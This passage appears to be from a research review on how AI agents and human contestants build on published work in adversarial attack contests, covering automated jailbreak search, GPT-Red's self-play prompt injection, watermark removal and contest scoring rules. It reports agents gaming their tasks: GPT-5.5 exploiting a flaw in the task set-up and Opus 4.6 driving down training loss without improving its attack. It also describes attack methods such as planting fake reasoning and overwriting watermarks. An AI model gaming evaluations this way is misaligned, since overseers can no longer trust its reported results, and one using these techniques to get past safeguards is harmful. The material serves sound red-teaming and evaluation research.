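A second experiment did include tuned versions of published attacks. The researchers used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, to run 100 trials on each of 25 attacks. Each program had to make a model produce ten random tokens from a 15-token input. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the score depends only on how well the program searches. The table gives the loss on targets the agent hadn't seen, where lower is better. In the first five rows, the two middle columns show whichever attack did best on that model.

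| Target model | Published attacks | Published attacks, tuned | The agent's best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Lowest average for a single attack | 3.23 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

On average, tuning alone closed 52% of the gap between the best published attack and the agent's program. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, published attacks beat the agent's program, although an entrant wouldn't have known in advance which attack to pick. The agent had worked on Llama-2-7B during development, so unfamiliarity can't explain why its program did worse there.

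The researchers then used the programs to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agent's best program succeeded in all 50 prompt injection tests, compared with 82% for the best tuned published attack. Neither the agent nor the tuning program had used this model when developing or tuning the attacks.

### How much of the agents' work was new

To judge originality, the researchers traced each version back to the ones it built on. They separated structural changes from changes in settings and identified which published attack each component came from. They do not mention outside judges, but they released the programs so others can check the findings.

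They concluded that most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing attacks, with no fundamentally new algorithm. The best program on random targets combines two published techniques, one that searches over blends of tokens before choosing real ones and one that rescales gradients inside the model. The agent then tried 46 variants that changed only the settings. Another model, Kimi K2.6, found the same combination in a separate run, which suggests that anyone with the same library could easily have found it.

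The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape a stalled search, such as changing some tokens at random and continuing. They didn't clearly help. In the random-token run, the best version with such a mechanism reached a training loss of 0.369, while the tuned combination reached 0.116. The program that got 80% of requests past the filter also included an escape mechanism, but that mechanism came from a 2003 optimisation handbook, and there is no published score for the program without it. By the four grades, the agents' work is recombination and engineering refinement, with an occasional modest new component.

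The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged originality, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a person can try part of an idea and see where it fails. They therefore regard the results as a lower limit on what agents can do.

GPT-5.5 produced the least conventional solution. Within eight attempts, it found that the input was long enough to contain the target tokens. Exploiting this gave the lowest loss of any agent, 0.04 on unseen targets, but the researchers excluded the result because it didn't improve the search. On Meta-SecAlign, GPT-5.5 did worse than the tuned published attacks. Like the 2024 contestants who compared the organisers' five models, it had exploited the way the task was built, but its shortcut was much less useful outside the task than theirs.

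Opus 4.6 also raised its score without improving its attack. After about 95 versions in one run, it began searching for lucky starting points and reusing earlier answers. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, which would have looked like a breakthrough to an organiser who saw only the training scores, but the attack did no better on unseen requests.

Techniques from recent papers don't always help an agent. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that searched for jailbreak strategies against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The strategies that had worked best on easier targets failed completely at first. In the fifth round, a new combination succeeded in 3 of 66 attempts, and none of the ideas the agent later took from recent papers consistently beat that result.

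This is weak evidence against the literature. The agent estimated in its notes that the true success rate was 1% to 2%, or about one success in 66 attempts, so a real improvement could easily go unnoticed. The automatic judges also disagreed, with one flagging 0.8% of responses as successful attacks and another 10%.

### GPT-Red and the human contestants

OpenAI built GPT-Red to find prompt injections that work on its own models. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack worked on a defender, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones.

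To compare AI attackers with people, OpenAI took scenarios from the 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge, removed the human attacks and had AI attackers write new ones against GPT-5.1. In its announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. OpenAI built the replica of the contest, the attacker and the target model, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test.

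It's unclear what the 13% measures. The announcement calls it a share of scenarios, but the paper describes the same comparison using average success rates. If 13% is the success rate of a typical human attack, the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded could be far higher. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may think of kinds of attack that it doesn't try.

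GPT-Red's training was a huge search for new attacks, so its success doesn't show what can be done with published material alone. The ordinary GPT-5.5 is better evidence. It did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target. This suggests that the average human attack in the data required little knowledge beyond what a general model already had.

That knowledge may have come from papers and public examples, or from the contest. OpenAI holds contest data, and Wallace and colleagues rule out overlap only with the scenarios used in GPT-Red's own training.

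GPT-5.5 did much better when it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten separate data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones, but GPT-Red also solved harder ones that GPT-5.5 didn't. GPT-Red's extra training therefore seems to help most on tasks that ordinary knowledge isn't enough to solve.

Another experiment in the paper helps to separate the effects of persistence and adaptation, which Nasr and colleagues' comparison of static and adaptive attacks couldn't do. An attacker model with no special training made either a series of independent attempts or the same number of attempts, revising its attack after each response. More attempts helped in both cases, but the revised attacks succeeded more often, especially when the number of attempts was large.

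One of the attacks GPT-Red discovered disguises the attacker's text as the target model's own reasoning. It worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time in tests of direct prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues describe the attack as novel but acknowledge that another research group found it at about the same time.

Human contestants also seem to have thought of planting fake reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues found that this was the most successful kind of attack in the 2025 contest, although it rarely worked there. GPT-Red may have found the method independently and made it much more effective, but it was probably not the first to use it.

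### The same agent with and without the published work

None of these results shows how much an agent gains from the published record. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same target and budget, with and without the papers and code. *Claudini* comes closest to this comparison. It repeats the random-token search on Qwen-2.5-7B with only GCG in the agent's library. The table gives the best training loss, where lower is better.

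| Agent | GCG only | All 33 attacks and their results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Unmodified GCG has a loss of 7.62 on this model's unseen targets. If GCG's training loss is similar, Opus 4.6 achieved about 73% of its improvement without the library, or 31% on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.5 achieved only about 24%, or 12% on the logarithmic scale, and spent most of the run adjusting GCG's settings. So the library's value depended heavily on the agent.

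The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the library, because both agents still had internet access. Opus 4.6 used the internet to find another published attack and download a small model to run it with. The agents with the full library also started from the strongest published attack instead of GCG, so they had a better starting point as well as more to read. The paper appears to report only one run for each combination of agent and library, although two runs of the same agent can produce quite different programs.

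No published study appears to have run the full experiment, which would compare agents given only the target and the rules, agents also given the papers, and agents given both the papers and the code. It would need a new defence, no internet access and several runs under each condition. Contest organisers could run it after their contest closed, whatever their rules on AI assistance, and compare the agents with the winner.

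*Auto-ART* (2026) proposes a benchmark that would partly address the problem of training data. It would use only defences released after a model's training ended, and it would include canary strings, unique pieces of text that reveal whether a model has seen the files before. The proposal is untested. It would keep the answer out of the training data, but the model would still know about older attacks, so an agent denied the GCG paper might still be able to write GCG from memory.

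A true comparison would require a model whose training ended before the relevant attack papers appeared. For GCG, that means a model from before mid-2023, which would probably be too weak to carry out the search. The experiment is more practical for recent attacks, because a capable model trained before their publication may already exist. If that model reached the winner's score only when given the papers and code, this would be strong evidence that the published material accounted for the win.

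## Rules on what entrants may see, reuse and must disclose

Organisers control much of what entrants can start from by choosing which code to hand out, how much an attacker learns about the target, and who sees an attack once it has worked. A rulebook is good evidence of what organisers tried, but it doesn't show that a rule worked. Testing that would require running the same contest with and without the rule, as in the TopCoder experiment on shared code.

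A competition proposal isn't reliable evidence of what the organisers did. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues planned to supply four targeted attacks as baselines, allow one submission a day per track and set aside 4,500 secret test images. Their later account, published under the same title in 2020, lists three targeted attacks, five submissions a day and 600 test images.

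### Baselines in the Adversarial Vision Challenge

The challenge ran from July to November 2018 and, like the NIPS 2017 contest, had one track for defences and two for attacks. An attack program could send a model up to 1,000 altered versions of each image, but got back only the label the model gave. The attack score was the median size of the change needed to fool the five best models, so a lower score was better.

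Entrants received a kit on opening day with five untargeted and three targeted attacks, three trained models, 500 practice images and a reading list. One of the attacks, the Boundary Attack, was only a few months old. It starts from an image that the model already labels the way the attacker wants, then takes small random steps towards the original image and keeps those that don't change the label. The kit also included an iterated transfer attack for the untargeted track.

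The three best teams in each attack track described their methods. Two teams placed in both tracks, so there are four accounts.

| Team | Untargeted | Targeted | Supplied or public parts | The team's addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JeromeR | 1st | 3rd | Boundary Attack, a single-step gradient attack | Its own gradient attack and 11 surrogate models |
| Petuum-CMU | 3rd | 1st | Three attacks from a public library | Surrogates trained with its own method |
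| csy530216 | 2nd | not in top 3 | A supplied model, to find a starting image | An evolutionary search similar to the Boundary Attack |
| ttbrunner | not in top 3 | 2nd | Boundary Attack, two supplied models | Smoother noise, and steps guided by the models |

All four entries belong to families represented in the kit. The kit may have drawn entrants towards those families, but they were also the best-known methods at the time. In the targeted track, the organisers dropped the transfer attack they had planned to supply, and the first- and third-placed teams used transfer attacks anyway. This is only weak evidence that the kit didn't influence entrants' choices, because they could easily have adapted the untargeted version.

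The ttbrunner entry gives the best measure of how much the kit helped. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) reports a median change of 20.2 for the Boundary Attack without the entry's additions. Replacing the attack's random noise with Perlin noise, a smooth pattern introduced in computer graphics in 1985, lowered the median to 15.1. Steering the steps with gradients from two of the supplied models lowered it further to 9.5. The supplied models therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement, at least when added after the Perlin noise.

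Most of the other winning attacks relied on larger collections of carefully trained surrogates, according to Brunner and colleagues. The organisers supplied trained models, which let a team without such a collection finish second. Public attack code did not give every team an equal chance. Petuum-CMU took all its attack code from a library, but its entry stood out for the quality of its surrogates. It had trained them with TRADES, its own method, which also won the defence track.

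Many entrants seem to have gained little from the kit. As a trial, Brunner and colleagues entered the untargeted track with an attack that only guessed at random, using Perlin noise. It was good enough for the top ten, although all 96 participants had the Boundary Attack's code.

Baseline code released on the first day helps newcomers, while a delay, such as the month's wait in the Trojan Horse Hunt, favours teams that can build their own tools. Early baselines can also influence the other side of a two-sided contest. Under the 2018 proposal, entrants would first have faced the supplied attacks and models, so a weak set would have rewarded early entries for beating attacks that no serious opponent would use.

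### What attackers know about the target

The 2024 contest "Erasing the Invisible" tested invisible watermarks, hidden signals that let a detector recognise an image as AI-generated. Entrants had to remove the watermarks from 300 images per track without spoiling the pictures. They received no information about the watermarks in the black-box track, but in the "beige-box" track each image came with a label naming the watermarking method.

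The organisers of Erasing the Invisible wanted the black-box track to imitate companies that keep their methods secret and the beige-box track to encourage new attacks. But they put $5,100 of the $7,000 prize money into the black-box track. The competition received 2,722 submissions from 298 teams (Ding, 2025, *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*). On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images.

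*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025), by the team that won both tracks, explains that half of the beige-box images carried a modified version of StegaStamp, a watermark with public code. The team used that code to make 1,000 pairs of images with opposite hidden messages, then trained a network to turn one image in each pair into the other. The other half carried a variant of a watermark called TreeRing, and for these the team only had to shift the picture sideways by a few pixels and repair the edge.

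The fifth-placed team relied even more directly on public code. Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*, read each hidden message with StegaStamp's own decoder, reversed every bit and wrote the result back with StegaStamp's own encoder. This removed all 150 StegaStamp watermarks. The contest's score combined the share of watermarks still detected, A, with the loss of image quality, Q, and lower was better:

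score = √(A² + Q²)

With A = 0 and Q = 0.130, the attack would have scored 0.130 on those images, compared with the winner's 0.157 for the whole track. The team presumably lost its advantage on the TreeRing half. Entrants knew which software to download because the organisers had named the watermark, and the public version of StegaStamp was still useful despite the organisers' modifications.

In the black-box track, the winners inspected all 300 images and sorted them by the traces the watermarks had left. They combined the methods from the beige-box track with regeneration, in which an image-generating model adds noise to a picture and reconstructs it. The image counts come from the lists that Shamshad and colleagues published.

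| Trace | Images | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 102 | Strong regeneration |
| Marks near the border | 49 | The trained network from the beige-box track |
| Circles in the image's frequencies | 49 | The trained network from the beige-box track |
| Squares in the image's frequencies | 100 | Weak regeneration, then the sideways shift |

The winners used only partly different methods in the track where they knew less. For 198 of the 300 images, they used something they had also used in the better-informed track. The two tracks ran at the same time and teams could enter both, so what a team learned from the labels in one track could help it in the other. Two of the top three teams were the same in both tracks.

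The winners' score was slightly better in the black-box track, at 0.143. The images and the mix of watermarks differed between the tracks, so the better score doesn't show that the labels were useless. To measure how much the labels helped, the organisers could have given two groups of teams the same images and told only one group which watermarks the images contained.

When organisers name the target's defence, entrants who can find and run the relevant published code have an advantage, and the contest can become a search for the right repository. Keeping the defence secret instead favours entrants who can recognise it from its traces, which takes skill but often depends on having seen that defence before.

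### Hidden evaluation cases

In the watermark contest, the organisers scored the same images that entrants had downloaded, so the winners could examine each image by eye and choose a treatment for it. They could also check their scores five times a day in each track, or up to 265 times over the 53-day submission phase. These rules favour patient entrants, and a method tuned this way may not work on other images.

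The Adversarial Vision Challenge kept the 500 images for its final secret, much as the NIPS 2017 organisers had done with theirs. Entrants had to submit programs that ran without their help. Under that rule, the watermark winners would have had to automate the sorting they did by hand.

Testing entries on secret cases takes a lot of computing when attackers can query the models. Brendel and colleagues estimate that testing 100 attacks on 100 models, with 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, could take one graphics processor 925 days. They reduced this to at most 82 days by holding knockout rounds. The first round used only ten images and eliminated half of the entries, so a good attack could be eliminated by bad luck. Even with knockout rounds, the organisers needed $65,000 worth of sponsored computing. A smaller organiser might have to limit the number of entries or test them less reliably.

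### Publishing attacks every week

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a much more open contest, with no end date, in which defenders would build a model to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers would receive the model's weights and all its code. They could submit any image, as long as every human judge agreed on what it showed. The model could decline to answer when it was unsure, but a single confident mistake would count as a break.

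Every Friday, the organisers would publish that week's attack images. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days. The other half would fund small prizes for breaking a previously unbroken defence, shared among the teams that broke it in the same week. Sharing would reduce the advantage of being a few hours faster, but a team with known attacks ready to run would still have a head start over one that needed a month to develop an idea.

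Under the plan, a new defence would be eligible only if it resisted every attack image submitted so far. This would stop attackers from winning with an old image, but they would have the new model's weights and could run the same published attack again to produce a new one. The prize was for the first break of each defence, whether or not the method was new.

Defenders could have exploited the same safeguard by storing the published images and declining to answer whenever an input closely resembled one. But someone might have noticed, because the organisers required readable code and a review board would choose which defences carried a prize.

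Weekly publication favours defenders and newcomers, who can study what has just worked. It also gives attackers a reason to hold back a good idea, because it could help defenders block the idea before the attacker has used it on several defences. But the organisers planned to publish only images, so other entrants would have had to infer the method, which is easy for a rotated photograph but much harder for a subtle pattern of pixels.

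The plan also restricted who could attack. A team could submit up to ten attacks a day if one of its email addresses appeared on a paper on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Everyone else had to write to the review board. Brown and colleagues gave the cost of human judging as the reason. The rule would have favoured academics over hobbyists, who have done well in several other contests. A published paper is also little indication of whether someone's next attack will be original. A cheaper filter would be to run the model first and send judges only the images it got wrong.

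Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up that tested defences against three fixed attacks. They expected some entrants to beat these attacks without making their models more robust, and published a defence of a few lines to show how. It added random noise to the input and rounded the model's confidence to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the decision boundary that the Boundary Attack follows, and the rounding removed the small changes in confidence that another attack used to estimate the gradient. The defence stopped both attacks completely, although neither trick would have hindered an attacker who adapted to it. Tricks of this kind could not beat the third attack, which tried many rotations and shifts.

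The warm-up was still hard to pass honestly. An ordinary classifier from Google Brain, listed on GitHub's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* in October 2018, scored 98.8% on one of the tests and 2.5% on another. By April 2020 a team had claimed to solve the warm-up and the organisers were preparing to launch the full contest, according to a copy of the project's status page on Ecosyste.ms. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* dates the last code change to September 2020. No results from the full contest appear to have been published, so it provides no evidence on whether weekly publication encourages new attacks.

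The closest practical test is the second phase of LLMail-Inject, where the organisers tried to block paraphrases of earlier successful attacks. That rule restricted the attackers' wording, whereas the 2018 plan put the burden on defenders. In both cases the organisers could check for repeated content far more easily than for repeated ideas.

### Outside models and AI assistants

The watermark winners used a public image generator, the published StegaStamp model and ChatGPT, which wrote captions to guide image regeneration. The contest's rules (Erasing the Invisible, 2024) set no limit on outside models and don't mention AI assistants or autonomous agents. A general clause lets the organisers adjust the rules in unexpected situations.

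Allowing outside models helps small teams, since few could train an image generator themselves, but it also favours teams that can pay for better models or more computing. A ban would be very hard to enforce if entrants upload only finished images or numbers. It would be easier to enforce if entrants submit programs and the organisers run them without internet access, but the organisers could not tell from the code whether a person or an AI agent had written it.

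Banning AI assistants would mostly restrict entrants who are honest about using them. It might be better to allow assistants but require prize-winners to state which they used and hand over the logs. Entrants could leave things out, but organisers would at least have a record of which ideas came from a person, an agent or a paper the agent had read. Limiting submissions would also help, because an agent can easily keep trying. The limits would help less in a white-box contest, where the agent can test its attacks without submitting them.

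Agents also complicate rules against sharing. The watermark contest allowed general discussion but prohibited teams from sharing code with each other. It also limited each participant to one account and one team. If two teams gave the same agent the same public papers, they might submit nearly identical programs without breaking these rules. Organisers who treated similar code as proof of cheating would risk disqualifying two innocent teams.

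### Disclosure by the winners

Entrants in the Adversarial Vision Challenge had to release their code as open source to qualify for the final scoring. This condition appears in the 2018 proposal, the later account and the rules on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018). Prize-winners in the watermark contest only had to show their code to the organisers, who checked that it was legitimate.

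Private checks can be enough to catch an invalid entry, as in the 2020 malware contest, where a winner's write-up revealed a fault in the organisers' system. But they don't let outsiders judge how much of an entry was new. For the watermark contest, outsiders have to rely on what teams chose to publish. Shamshad and colleagues' account is especially useful because it lists failures. For example, they followed the method of an existing watermark benchmark to attack several image encoders, but the attack had no meaningful effect.

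Public release mainly benefits later entrants. Brunner and colleagues chose smooth noise because they knew from the 2017 contest's published reports that several of the best defences had filtered out fine noise. This is fairly direct evidence that disclosure in one contest improved an attack in the next.

Requiring entrants to disclose their code disadvantages those whose methods have commercial value, and some may stay away, though nobody has measured how many. Code alone can also be hard to interpret, especially if it contains dozens of abandoned experiments. The 2018 organisers dealt with this by inviting the top three teams in each track to explain their methods, so accounts exist for every top-three place.

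### Open baselines or secrecy

Good baselines let more people compete, but they may lead entrants to refine the same approach. Secrecy might preserve variety, but there is stronger evidence that it rewards teams that already have private code or models.

Petuum-CMU's surrogates are a clear example of a private advantage, and the ttbrunner entry shows that supplied models can partly make up for the lack of one. Cases where secrecy produced variety are much harder to find. The watermark contest banned teams from sharing code, yet the first- and fifth-placed teams both attacked StegaStamp by using its public encoder to write the opposite message. In 2018, the second-placed teams in two different tracks both switched to smoother noise. The documented methods in the Trojan Horse Hunt were also similar, despite the delayed baseline.

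Entrants read the same papers and download the same libraries, so withholding one more program may change little. But these cases all come from leading teams, and secrecy may have produced more variety lower in the rankings, where few people publish their methods.

Hou and colleagues found that additional teams on Kaggle improved the best score less when more notebooks were shared, which is the best evidence that openness can do harm. They studied solutions that entrants posted during a contest, and an organiser's baseline is usually further from a winning entry. It therefore seems reasonable to release strong baselines and trained models on the first day, and to keep entrants' successful attacks private until the contest closes.

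This arrangement would still leave newcomers behind teams with better private models, and it would deprive weaker entrants of notebooks they could learn from. It could also fail if all the baselines used the same method. The 2018 kit reduced that risk by including simple noise, random search and transfer attacks. Entrants who wanted to improve on the supplied code therefore had to choose one of several directions or combine two, as ttbrunner did.

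## Scoring and judging for originality

Organisers who release strong baselines make it easier to see what an entrant added, but only if the score accounts for those baselines. Most attack contests rank entrants by success rate or a similar measure, so a copied attack scores the same as an original one that breaks as many targets.

Suppose a contest has ten targets, and a published attack breaks targets 1 to 6. One entrant, the copier, runs that attack unchanged. The other, the inventor, develops a new attack that breaks targets 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

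| Measure | Copier | Inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Targets broken | 6 | 6 |
| Targets broken, minus the public attack's total | 0 | 0 |
| Targets broken that the public attack missed | 0 | 3 |
| Targets that no other entrant broke | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with the public attack counted as an entrant | 0 | 3 |

To separate these two entries, the organisers have to compare results target by target, because subtracting the best prior art's total from each entry's total does not distinguish them. Counting the targets that nobody else broke works if the organisers also enter the public attack themselves. Otherwise the copier, as the only person who ran that attack, gets sole credit for targets 4 to 6.

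Neither of the better measures distinguishes a new idea from extra effort. If the copier broke target 7 by tuning the public attack for a week, that would count as much as breaking a target with a new principle. And if two inventors found the same attack independently, neither would have a target that only they had broken.

### Credit for speed and rarity

SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, ran a capture-the-flag contest in 2024 in which defenders protected a secret held by a language model and attackers tried to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) explains that the organisers wanted to reward attackers who extracted many secrets, used few chats and were among the first to break a defence. Attackers who broke a defence later earned fewer points for it. The organisers adjusted the scoring at the start so that time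 zones and slow connections would matter less.

Using few chats could reflect patience rather than insight, because only chats in the evaluation phase counted. In an earlier reconnaissance phase, attackers could query every defence as often as they liked, so they could practise until they needed only a few chats for the score.

LLMail-Inject, the simulated email contest, used a similar bonus for speed. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the factor as

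order factor = max(0.75, 0.95ⁿ)

where n is the number of teams that had already solved the level. The first team gets full credit, the second gets 95% and the sixth gets 77%. Everyone after that gets 75%.

In the invented contest, this factor would favour the copier, who has working code on the first day and scores 6 by being first on all six targets. The inventor is first on three targets and second on three, and scores 5.85. Being early is a sign of originality only if nobody had a ready-made attack when the contest opened.

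LLMail-Inject also gave fewer points for levels that more teams solved, which is a better rule for this purpose. If ten people ran the public attack, targets 1 to 6 would lose value and targets 8 to 10 would not, so the inventor would win. The organisers wouldn't need to know which attack was public. However, few teams may solve a level because few try it, as the unopened last challenges in the HackerOne contest suggest.

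HackAPrompt's organisers, Schulhoff and colleagues, set the value of each challenge in advance by rating its difficulty from 1 to 10 after discussing their own tests. Entrants then know how much each challenge is worth, but the weights are only as accurate as the organisers' guesses. A challenge the organisers find hard may be easy for an entrant who has read the relevant paper.

### The prize for the shortest prompt

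Nasr and colleagues ran a human contest alongside their automated attacks. It had 40 challenges, each with a $200 prize for the shortest successful prompt. Other contestants could "steal" the prize by finding a shorter one. The organisers say they chose this rule to encourage innovation.

The rule probably rewards polishing more than invention. Someone who finds a new approach that works in 60 tokens gets nothing if a rival succeeds with 59. An original idea that needs a long set-up can't compete. Nasr and colleagues describe a contestant's routine as submitting a few prompts, examining the ones that worked and shortening the best.

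A length penalty can still lead to unexpected solutions. In HackAPrompt, which also penalised length, several teams solved one challenge with two tokens, a solution nobody would reach by deleting words from a long prompt. To find out whether the penalty led more often to new approaches or to shorter versions of old ones, the organisers could compare each winning prompt with the one it displaced and count how often the approach changed.

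Most of the prize money depended on a different score, which gave each successful prompt 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The top seven contestants shared $14,600, with $8,000 for first place. Cutting a prompt from 200 tokens to 100 raises its score from 4,800 to 4,900, or about 2%, while breaking one more challenge adds almost 5,000 points. The main ranking therefore rewarded breaking many challenges, and length mattered mainly between contestants who had broken the same number.

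There is a theoretical argument for such a large first prize. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model contestants who divide their effort between creative work and "mechanistic" work, meaning standard steps that need no expertise:

expected performance = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

Here a is creative effort, b is mechanistic effort, θ is the contestant's ability and γ is the capability of the available AI tools. Creative effort is more productive for more able contestants, while better AI tools make mechanistic effort more productive for everyone. In the model, prizes that rise more steeply toward the top ranks reduce the share of contestants who respond to competition with mechanistic effort alone. If AI tools become good enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort and the ranking no longer reveals ability.

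Qiu and colleagues tested other parts of the model on Kaggle data, but not the effect of steeper prizes. Even in the model, steeper prizes lead contestants of middling ability to increase both kinds of effort, not only creative effort.

### Penalties for detection

A contest can also penalize known attacks. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybersecurity contest in which 52 people in 12 teams broke into a simulated company network monitored by intrusion detectors. Each alert added points to a team's penalty, with severe alerts adding more, and the team with the lowest penalty won.

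Before the contest, the organisers tested their planned attacks and tuned two open-source detectors until the detectors caught every attack. A team that ran a standard attack in the standard way would therefore lose points. Kern and colleagues later found that 11 of the 32 techniques they examined had triggered no alert from any detector.

Avoiding detection didn't always take much ingenuity. One command raised an alert when a team ran it through one kind of remote-control program but not another. Swapping one familiar tool for another counts as engineering refinement at most under the four grades.

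The main prize also worked against the scoring. It went to the overall winner, and only one team completed both objectives. That team had concentrated on finishing and came last for stealth on the first objective. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that the prizes sometimes drew teams away from stealth, the behaviour the researchers most wanted to study.

### Novelty as a judging criterion

Some organisers give explicit credit for originality. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a contest at CSAW, a cybersecurity event, where teams built language-model systems to solve hacking challenges. In 2024, solved challenges made up 50% of the score, creativity 30% and the quality of the presentation 20%.

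With those weights, a team that solved every challenge and presented its work perfectly, but showed no creativity, would score 70. A team that solved only 60% of the challenges but earned full marks in the other categories would score 80. Creativity can therefore decide who wins, so the result depends heavily on how consistently the judges mark it.

The CSAW organisers also banned public write-ups and outside code. They read each team's logs and gave no points for a correct answer that appeared without the steps leading to it. This is a strong check against pasted solutions, but it may not catch a language model whose training data included a similar write-up, because its logs would look like ordinary reasoning.

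In 2025, OpenAI ran a Kaggle challenge to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, reports a prize pool of $500,000 for "novel" vulnerabilities, meaning ones that nobody had identified before. Entrants looked for problems such as deception, sabotage and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

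According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming*, the judging criteria included severity, breadth of harm, novelty and reproducibility. The judges were experts from several laboratories, including OpenAI, and every entrant had to explain their strategy and how they found the flaw. The magazine doesn't give weights for the criteria, but if these four counted equally, a well-known flaw could still earn 75% of the marks by scoring perfectly on everything except novelty.

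One entrant's account suggests that the judges accepted work that extended older ideas. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner reports receiving an honourable mention for experiments that built on earlier research and applied an existing hypothesis in a new way. The judges praised the entry's work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model underperforms when it seems to be under test. Because the entry combined a new finding with a borrowed starting point, a single mark for novelty would have to average the two.

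Prize-winners and honourable mentions presented their work at a closing workshop. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner highlights a project that got past the model's rules by adding made-up reasoning to the prompt. Contestants in the 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge also planted fake reasoning, and GPT-Red later used a similar technique. Judges can more easily say whether an idea is new to them than decide who had it first, which would require exact dates and access to other contests' private logs.

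### Automatic and human judges

Before judging an attack's originality, someone has to decide whether it worked, and even that is difficult to automate. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe their attack system for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a tournament in which attackers try to get coding assistants to produce malicious code or explain how to cause harm. To train and test their own automatic judges, they collected conversations from two tournaments and seven practice rounds. Some labels came from static analysis, which inspects code without running it, and others from human annotators.

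The collection contains 844 examples of malicious code and 181 of malicious explanations, so code makes up 82% of the violations. Violations made up 58% of the conversations labelled for code and 11% of those labelled for explanations. Attackers may have found code easier to obtain, or the two kinds of label may differ in strictness. These figures come from one team's training data, not the tournament's official count of successful attacks.

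The judges the team tried made very different mistakes.

| Judge | Task | Share of its alarms that were correct | Share of violations it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained for the task | Code | 62.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | Code | 88.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained for the task | Explanations | 84.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, untrained for the task | Explanations | 86.0% | 27.1% |

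Horal and colleagues chose the second and third judges for tournaments because false alarms would have misdirected their attack planning. That choice suits an attacker, but an organiser who used the same judges would miss a quarter of the code violations and a third of the explanations. The judges might miss unusual attacks most often, since the trained judge learned from earlier ones, though the team didn't test this.

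Automatic scores can also reward something that isn't an attack. One of the automated attackers Nasr and colleagues trained scored highly against the StruQ defence by repeating the same text many times. This exploits a general tendency of language models and provides little information about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such cases. In the human contest, people reviewed only the decisions that contestants appealed. Appeals can correct unfair failures, but contestants have no reason to appeal successes they didn't earn.

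Human judges don't necessarily consider originality, either. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry trade association GSMA, an attack succeeds if two of three judges approve it. Entrants are ranked by number of successes, then by success rate, then by who finished earliest. A copied prompt would do as well there as under an automatic judge. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a winner describes a contest where a panel evaluated reports of flaws. Reports at least give judges a description of the problem to compare with known ones.

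A program can measure how much a new prompt differs from earlier ones. *AgenticRed* (2026), which describes an automated search for attack systems, uses the same kind of meaning vectors that exposed reused templates in the 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge. It scores a new prompt p by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among earlier successes:

novelty(p) = (1/k) · Σ d(p, qⱼ)

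If k is 2 and the nearest earlier successes are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. Organisers could use this score to reduce the credit for near-copies. But the comparison includes only the system's own successes, so a prompt copied from a paper would look new the first time. To detect such copies, organisers would have to add published attacks to the collection beforehand.

Like the vocabulary groups in LLMail-Inject, the measure can also mistake an old trick in new words for a new one. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues grouped its best candidates by length and diversity to keep similar ones from dominating. Its attacks varied widely in format and language but seemed to rely on familiar strategies.

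### Coding originality after a contest

Originality is easier to assess once the contest is over and the judges have time to look things up. No attack contest discussed here has published a systematic assessment of this kind, but organisers could do one in five steps:

1. Before opening, make a dated list of the relevant papers, code and model weights, including the starter kit.
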